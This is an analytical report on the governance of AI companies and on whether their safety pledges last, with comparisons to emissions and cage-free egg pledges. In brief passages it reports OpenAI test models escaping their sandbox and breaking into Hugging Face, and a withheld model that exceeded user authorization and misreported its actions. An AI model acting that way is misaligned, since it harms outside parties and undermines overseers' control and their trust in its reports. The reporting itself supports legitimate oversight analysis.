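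The trust gained a majority on Anthropic's board early but held it only briefly. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes in an online discussion of the trust that it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026, and that Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. Another of the trust's directors resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the seat was still empty in early October. The vacancy left three trust-appointed directors out of six, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking any tie.

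Anthropic's 2023 description of its Long-Term Benefit Trust included a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that, without the percentages, outsiders had no reason to believe the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

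The company's certificate of incorporation gives the trust more protection. Just before the stock market listing, it allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of other shareholders consented, according to loops. But the trust agreement, which would contain any power to dissolve the trust, was still private. The agreement lets the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders enforce the trust, so those who could sue the trustees mostly have money in the company.

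### Anthropic after its stock market listing

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, says the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the board. It also says the seven founders have a separate share, Class F, with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters.

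The trust's majority depends on one seat. Stokel-Walker reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Ortutay, however, reports that it elects three directly and nominates the fourth, but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If the founders object, the trust can count on only three of the seven votes.

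Public shareholders can't overrule Anthropic's trust on their own, because together they hold at most 49.9 percent of the general vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule it if employees, whose class of stock lets them vote on certain protected matters, side with them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff overcame their board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff now have a formal vote, which they could use to protect the company's mission or to help override it.

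Anthropic's trust should become more powerful over time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a hostile shareholder could not replace the whole board at once.

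Whether the trust would then protect safety depends on its trustees. In October 2026 they were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former central banker and a physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Under the filing, the trust also has no say in strategy or day-to-day management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees who thought a model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

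The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue over the company's public benefit purpose. They need only $2 million worth of stock to sue a listed company, rather than the 2 percent stake required if it is unlisted, which would cost $30 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion.

### Whether the structures have held

The best evidence that these structures work is that in 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, even though investors were pushing for it. The attorneys general could not have forced it to do so if it had started as an ordinary company, because they would have had no charity to protect. The nonprofit has now kept formal control for 11 years, through two changes of corporate structure.

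Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. Kolter's testimony weakens this objection, since his committee did delay two models. But he also said that the company had not pushed back, so the delays don't show what would happen if the committee demanded something the company strongly opposed.

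An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about the committee's capacity. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The committee has authority over model development as well as release, so it could have intervened. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the early warnings. Its members are part-time directors who may have no staff of their own to look for such problems.

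The strongest evidence that these structures failed concerns money. OpenAI's profit cap lasted six and a half years and ended when it began to hinder fundraising. Investors and staff also defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, which showed that the board depended on outside support, as Selznick saw in the Tennessee Valley Authority. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the bodies meant to protect the mission have kept more of their legal powers than of their independence. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee, and Anthropic's trust needs the founders' cooperation to fill its deciding seat.

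OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit would keep its power to appoint the company's directors unless the nonprofit's board agreed to give it up, and new shareholders would have a strong interest in asking the board to do so.

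## Whether companies do what they publicly pledge

A pledge can stay on a company's website unchanged while the company does nothing to fulfill it. Most AI safety pledges are too new or too vague to show how often this happens, but in other industries hundreds of pledges have reached their deadlines since 2020.

### Emissions targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of the company's emissions, either from its own operations or from the energy it bought. Of these companies, 633 (61 percent) met their target, 88 (8.5 percent) missed it, and the other 320 (31 percent) had not disclosed the result by 2021.

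Some of the silent companies had replaced the 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Others seem to have dropped a target they expected to miss. Of the silent companies that had promised an absolute cut, 63 percent would have missed it, judging by the emissions they reported. If that share held for all 320, companies would have missed about 290 targets in all, or 28 percent of the total. The pandemic explains little of the silence, because only 15 percent of these companies stopped reporting in 2020.

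The researchers found press coverage of only 3 of the 88 failures, and all three companies had already admitted the miss in their own sustainability reports. Only 26 of the failing companies made any such admission. Companies' environmental ratings and the tone of their press coverage had improved when they announced the targets, but missing a target had no measurable effect on either, or on share prices or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders.

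Kraft Heinz and FedEx may be exceptions. After headlines about their missed targets, their shares performed 4 to 6 percent worse than expected over about two weeks, and both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases can't establish a cause, but they suggest that a company risks more by admitting a failure than by quietly deleting the target.

Companies were more likely to meet their targets in low-emission industries, where cutting emissions was easier, than in high-emission ones (70 percent against 56 percent). Ambitious targets were no more likely to fail than modest ones. Companies also did better in countries with a freer press. But in countries that require environmental disclosure, only 57 percent met their targets, against 71 percent elsewhere, mostly because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure may prefer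 dropping a target to missing it publicly. Alternatively, companies in countries without disclosure requirements may report their successes less reliably.

These incentives now affect most large American companies. In 2025, 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target, according to *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026).

### Cage-free eggs

Campaigners watch food companies' animal welfare pledges much more closely. More than 2,700 companies have promised to stop using eggs from caged hens, according to *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025), a newsletter from a foundation that funds the campaigns.

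*Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas) reported that companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the cage-free egg pledges due by 2024. But about 40 percent of all pledges had a 2025 deadline, and once these came due the overall rate fell to 64 percent, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. The rate for the 2025 pledges alone must therefore be lower. According to EggTrack, a separate tracker run by the charity Compassion in World Farming, companies had fulfilled 48 percent of 415 pledges due that year (Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*).

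Companies that found the change easy probably chose early deadlines, while many others picked 2025 because campaigners pressed them or because it was the usual date. Anyone who judged all the pledges by those due first would have been far too optimistic. The same could happen with AI commitments, since companies tend to do the easiest parts first.

Companies can also avoid a visible failure by changing or withdrawing a pledge. Of 852 pledges that EggTrack assessed, companies postponed 61, removed the deadline from 29 and withdrew 50 entirely, a total of 16 percent. The food manufacturers Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed their pledges, while Hershey and Campbell's fulfilled theirs (Ohlemeier, 2026, *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*).

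However, a count of fulfilled pledges understates how much companies changed. Companies that reported to EggTrack had moved an average of 85 percent of the way to cage-free eggs. About 45 percent of American hens were cage-free by mid-2025, up from 13 percent a decade earlier, though state laws account for some of the increase.

Retailers that broke their pledges blamed weak demand, high prices and short supply. Bollard and Buckland tested the claim about high prices by comparing the supermarket chain Target's prices in two neighbouring states. In Chicago, where caged eggs are legal, the cheapest cage-free dozen cost $4.69 and the cheapest caged dozen $2.99. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. So Target could keep its promise when the law held it and its competitors to the same rule.

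Companies also kept simple pledges more often than complicated ones. The Better Chicken Commitment asks companies to meet five conditions for chickens raised for meat, including using slower-growing breeds, which cost more. According to Faunalytics, companies had fulfilled only 6 percent of these pledges due by 2025, and 76 percent of the companies with that deadline had not publicly reported any progress.

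### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to help users recognize AI-made content. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

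Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point if its own public documents through the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

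The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. The September group had at least 15 months to produce evidence, so the later start probably explains little of the gap.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made images and sound, at 92 percent. Half of them made no models that generate images or sound and got the points automatically, which raised the average. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent, still higher than any other area. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, at 17 percent, with 11 scoring zero. The second-lowest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent.

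These scores measure public evidence of compliance, and the companies had promised to publish information in only one of the eight areas. A company could protect its weights well and still score zero because it kept its defences secret to avoid helping thieves. But the researchers also gave credit for fairly small steps where a pledge was vaguely worded. Meta got its point on child protection for partnering with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

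It is also unclear how much the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do so anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

The commitment companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was easier to check because it had a deadline and called for a public document. Sixteen companies, and later four more, promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. By March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve were signatories, so about 60 percent of the signatories had published more or less on time. This is close to the success rate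 for emissions targets, but 20 companies are too few for the comparison to mean much.

METR's count also gives very different documents equal weight. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version in August 2025. Mistral AI, Zhipu and Inflection AI were among the signatories without a framework in the count.

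Publishing a framework is much easier than following it. Following it is hardest when a company's tests find a dangerous capability and the framework calls for a delay, and by then the company may have rewritten the framework.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a more expensive promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team over four years. The team, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

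Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had secured or the team's share of it, so outsiders could not check progress. The promise would also have become easier to keep each year, because it covered a fixed amount. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the promised fifth would shrink to about 7 percent of the total after one year and 2 percent after two.

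The four-year period runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still spend the promised amount through its other safety teams. But the people with the strongest reason to ask for it have left, and OpenAI hasn't published how much it has spent so far.

Other companies have also closed internal safety teams, and OpenAI has closed more than one.

| Team | Company | Period | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
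| Ethics and Society | Microsoft | By 2020 to March 2023 | More than 2 years |
| Responsible AI | Meta | 2019 to November 2023 | About 4 years |
| Superalignment | OpenAI | July 2023 to May 2024 | 10 months |
| AGI Readiness | OpenAI | Start unclear, to October 2024 | Unknown |
| Mission Alignment | OpenAI | September 2024 to February 2026 | About 16 months |

The table leaves out teams that still exist, such as Google DeepMind's, which dates from about 2016, so these lifetimes are shorter than is typical. A team's work can also continue after the team closes. Meta moved most of its Responsible AI staff to teams building generative AI, and Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. But the company usually loses a group with its own manager and budget, whose members can object when it neglects a promise they were hired to carry out.

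### When the company itself disappears

A pledge also depends on the survival of the company that made it. Daepp and colleagues found that listed companies have a half-life of about 12 years. At that rate, 84 percent last another three years, 56 percent another ten and 23 percent another 25. A typical listed company that made a climate promise in 2025 for 2050 would therefore probably not last until then.

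Many of those companies disappear because another company buys them. A buyer generally takes on a company's debts and contracts, but a voluntary pledge is usually neither, so the buyer can ignore the pledge unless it makes the same one. Young AI companies may well disappear at a higher rate, since many depend on a few investors and researchers.

Inflection AI, one of the seven original White House signatories, shows that a company can lose the ability to carry out a pledge without formally closing. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its roughly 70 staff, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection then began selling AI services to businesses under a new chief executive. It still signed the Seoul commitments that May.

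Inflection scored 37 percent in Wang and colleagues' study. It was the only one of the seven original signatories that did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked them in 2024 what they had done. Yet it was one of only two companies to get the point for empowering a trust and safety team, because the researchers scored documents and could not see how many people still worked there.

It is hard to say that Inflection broke its 2023 commitments, because the version it signed covered only models more powerful than any released at the time. A company that stops building such models can comply without testing or protecting anything. Inflection's former staff went to work under similar commitments at Microsoft, which had signed the same text.

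### The pact of September 2026

Trump did not cancel the companies' 2023 pledges when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. On 29 September 2026 he signed a new voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX).

The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls are meant to monitor what models can do, check whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking into other systems (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

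An outside auditor would improve on the 2023 commitments, which let the companies decide what evidence to publish. But a report that goes only to a company's board does not help the public check anything. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised them, so it will be hard to tell what the pact added.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no penalties for breaking it. He suggested that a committee of about 10 people would watch over it and said he would name someone to oversee it within days. He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they can't see inside each other's systems, and each has failures it might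 not want rivals to discuss.

Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which is the federal agency best placed to act on a broken public promise because it can sue companies for deceiving consumers. ABC News reported that by 8 November, nearly six weeks after the signing, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the pact.

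## How AI companies rewrite their safety commitments

A company that expects to miss a safety commitment can rewrite the commitment first. Nobody can then accuse the company of breaking the current text, so the change doesn't show up in a count of kept and broken promises. Companies revise their safety frameworks often. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of these frameworks, reached its ninth version in less than three years.

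### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic built its policy from if-then promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Version 1.0 also committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to follow its safety procedures.

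The dates below come from the version history that Anthropic keeps on its website.

| Version | In force from | Days until the next version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 392 | First version, with a general promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 167 | Temporary measures allowed in place of a pause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 44 | New thresholds for weapons development and AI research |
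| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 286 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 37 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 27 | Threshold for AI research clarified |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Long-Term Benefit Trust gains a role in outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 43 | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Still in force | Threshold for automated AI research revised |

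Anthropic's pause promise ended in two stages, though news coverage usually dates its end to February 2026. Version 2.0 of the policy replaced the general pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". If the required safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how companies change these policies, Zhu (2026) found no mention of this in Anthropic's own account of version 2.0.

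Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause. If a model in training turned out to be as capable as one that needed the stricter security standard, the company would stop training until that standard was in place. Version 3.0 removed this promise too, along with one to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. The general promise to pause had lasted 392 days, and the narrower one lasted another 497.

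Anthropic now promises to delay development only when it is in the lead, meaning it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. Anthropic may rarely have such a lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

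Version 3.0 also added three things:

- Risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They explain what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections are in place and how much risk remains.
- A roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets and not "hard commitments".
- Review of some risk reports by outside experts who see the full text or nearly all of it. When Anthropic published version 3.0, none of its models yet required this.

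Since then Anthropic has met some of its roadmap goals, including two by April 2026. In October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, ahead of the January 2027 target given in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Version 3.2 also strengthened the outside reviews by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and approve the reviewers.

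The smaller revisions matter because several changed a rule at about the time it began to constrain the company. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and version 2.0 extended the interval between tests to six months. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic first put its stricter safeguards into effect, version 2.2 narrowed the list of insiders its security had to protect against.

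Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.1 specified that AI would have to double the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. On 9 November it published a document saying that its newest model probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole.

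### Whether Anthropic was right to loosen it

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0. First, its thresholds had proved much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the RAND research institute judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

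People who defend the change argue that the promises of 2023 were badly calibrated. Anthropic wrote them when its models were essentially chat programs, and some of its numbers were guesses. Version 1.0 called for tests with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later admitted that it had no reliable way to measure such a margin. A rigid rule like this can waste effort on the wrong test. If a careful company had to pause and had no achievable way to resume, it could also leave the race to less careful ones.

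Critics reply that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding. In October 2023, *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, defended such policies as a practical way to get companies to stop. People may have relied on that description when they chose to work at Anthropic or argued against stricter laws because companies had made these promises. Anthropic itself writes that it wanted the policy to compel it to treat safeguards as requirements, which the policy can't do if the company removes requirements when they become too hard to meet.

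The defenders are right that details such as test intervals and safety margins should change as people learn more. But a badly drawn threshold should be redrawn, and that doesn't justify continuing once a model has clearly crossed it. Anthropic's justification for continuing is its third reason, that one company may not be able to put the necessary safeguards in place. It says it knew in 2023 that this was likely, and had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it happened. The original promise to pause covered this situation, so version 3.0 removed the promise in the case where it would have been hardest to keep.

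In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. The company gains those recruits when it announces the practice and keeps most of them if it later drops the practice. Similarly, the companies with emissions targets saw their ratings improve when they announced a target but not fall when they missed it.

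### How much of the change companies announce

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven of the developers had at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared the old and new texts for twelve revisions, promise by promise, which gave 710 entries.

A change counted as material if it altered what a promise covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, for example, but rewording a sentence without changing its force was not. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the promise had changed, and in which direction.

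- Meta's changelog says that its response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu coded this as announced.
- Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework, but not that the interval doubled from six months to twelve. This was partially announced.
- OpenAI dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, leaving only an optional clause. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this, so the change was silent.

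Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 36 percent, partially announced 34 percent and did not mention 30 percent. *Silent Revision* combines the last two groups in its headline figure, that 64 percent of changes are silent. This figure is easy to misread, because in about half of those cases the company at least pointed to the right part of the document.

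The table adds up the results by company.

| Company | Revisions compared | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 165 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 59 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% | 27% |
| Meta | 1 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
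| Microsoft | 1 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver | 1 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI | 4 | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Of the changes to existing promises, 75 percent weakened a promise, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies did not fully announce 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a promise. They failed to mention 33 percent of the first group at all and 30 percent of the second, so most of the gap comes from changes they mentioned but did not describe clearly.

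Anthropic has weakened the most promises, partly because it had made the most. It is also the only company that publishes redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit. It published them for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Its very long account of that version omits 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

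A redline shows what changed in a policy, but readers still have to judge which changes matter. Anthropic wrote that neither of its two main edits in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance. Zhu counted five material changes in that version, all marked in the redline, and four of them weakened a promise.

Some companies also replaced a policy file without giving it a new version number. In March 2025, Meta removed a few words from its framework, so it no longer covered models that matched the most capable ones without exceeding them.

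These counts have several weaknesses. Zhu was the only person who checked the coding, and the independent checks all came from versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. The checkers largely agreed on which changes were material, but agreed much less on whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The results also depend on how finely the text is divided, since the share not fully announced fell from 64 to 49 percent when Zhu counted sections of a document instead of single promises. Every material change counts equally, whether it is a small loss of detail or the end of a pause. No comparable study covers other industries, so it is hard to say whether AI companies are unusually quiet about their revisions.

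Zhu's counts and dates also allow a rough estimate of how long a promise keeps its full strength. The twelve revisions involved 536 promises that had been open to change for a combined total of about 423 years, and companies weakened, removed or moved 230 of them. This gives a hazard of 54 percent a year and a half-life of about 15 months. The true half-life is longer, perhaps twice as long, because the estimate leaves out the five companies that have never revised their frameworks and the time since each company's latest revision. Still, promises seem to last a much shorter time than the safety frameworks that contain them, and none of the twelve companies has withdrawn its framework entirely.

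### What changed at xAI and Google DeepMind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers the same twelve companies, but mostly at a single point in time. It scores each company's framework on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most of the companies could have promised much more than they did.

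xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during a study by Stelling and colleagues, who found that some of the companies' commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. The researchers argue that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat without a changelog.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety policy, from September 2025, made small edits that together make it harder to show that the company has broken the policy. The previous version set a threshold at AI substantially speeding up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version kept the word "substantially" but removed the number and the years, while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its definitions. It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". The next version, from April 2026, partly reversed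 the pattern, strengthening ten promises and weakening six.

xAI's changes were easier to see but came with no explanation. In August 2025 it dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its framework had also set a numerical limit for releasing a model, which was that it should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. The version of June 2026 replaced that with a general judgement about whether the risk is acceptable. A 50 percent limit was very lenient, but at least an outsider could check it.

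### Promises that depend on competitors

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it is in the lead has much the same effect.

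A simple example shows why companies want these clauses and why the clauses make each company's promise depend on the others'. Suppose companies A and B can each keep or drop an expensive safeguard. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's, counting both profit and safety in arbitrary units.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
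| A drops it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither company has promised anything, each does better by dropping its safeguard, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps its safeguard, and 1 instead of 0 if the other drops it. Both therefore drop their safeguards and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Firm promises from both could keep them at 3. But if A breaks its promise and B keeps its own, B gets 0. A competitor clause lets B drop its safeguard too and get 1. This is reasonable for B, but A's decision has then led to the loss of both safeguards.

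In principle, the clause can also discourage the first breach. If A knows that B will quickly follow, A can expect 4 only briefly, then 1, which may be worse than a steady 3. This works only if B can see what A is doing and A cares how B responds. The clause doesn't bind a third company that made no promise, and if that company releases an unprotected model, A and B can both relax their commitments.

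Clauses that allow a company to drop a safeguard when a competitor does can greatly shorten how long promises last. Suppose five companies each have a 10 percent yearly hazard of dropping a safeguard for reasons of their own. If their promises are independent, each has a half-life of about seven years. If all the others drop the safeguard as soon as the first company does, the hazard for the whole group is 50 percent a year and the half-life is 1.4 years. This is the worst case, because the clauses allow companies to follow a competitor but don't require it.

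The payoffs are invented, but employees describe a similar situation. In July 2026, 1,386 people who work at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together. Stelling and colleagues worry that if companies measure their risk against competitors', the whole industry's standards could slip over time.

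### Bans on military use

Google published a set of AI principles on 7 June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles listed uses of AI that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that broke international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that had no such list. The ban on weapons had lasted 2,434 days, or about six years and eight months.

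OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses until the company revised them on 10 January 2024. The previous version dated from 23 March 2023, so the ban lasted at least 293 days, and probably longer because earlier versions had similar restrictions. The new text still prohibited using OpenAI's products to develop weapons or harm people, but no longer excluded armed forces as customers.

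Neither company drew attention to what it had removed. OpenAI described its new policies as clearer, and the news site The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. Google added a note to its 2018 announcement saying it had updated its principles. In a separate post, Google executives explained the new principles and referred to a global competition for leadership in AI. By July 2025 both companies had contracts with the US defence department worth up to $200 million each.

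Google's ban lasted much longer than the pause in Anthropic's policy, but two cases are too few to show why. The ban may have lasted because it was simple and easy for employees to check, and because thousands of them had shown that they cared about it. Google may also have lost little business by keeping the ban in its early years, before armed forces wanted to buy large language models.

### Delays in 2026

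Despite these revisions, companies still sometimes hold back a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned an October launch in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

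OpenAI gave up a finished model a few weeks before launch because of how it behaved. The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that it did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorized and one of whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The decision is better evidence of a working standard than any published text, but outsiders can't easily tell which written promise, if any, required it. The delay was short, since by 1 December the British AI Security Institute had published tests of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

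Anthropic announced a broader slowdown on 30 November. It moved the start of its next leading model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the delay would be longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, three weeks after releasing its latest two.

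Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making AI more capable. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next one. Amodei recommended that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Outside estimates suggest that the two-week wait matters more than the six-week delay.

| Measure | Estimated effect | Source |
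|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |

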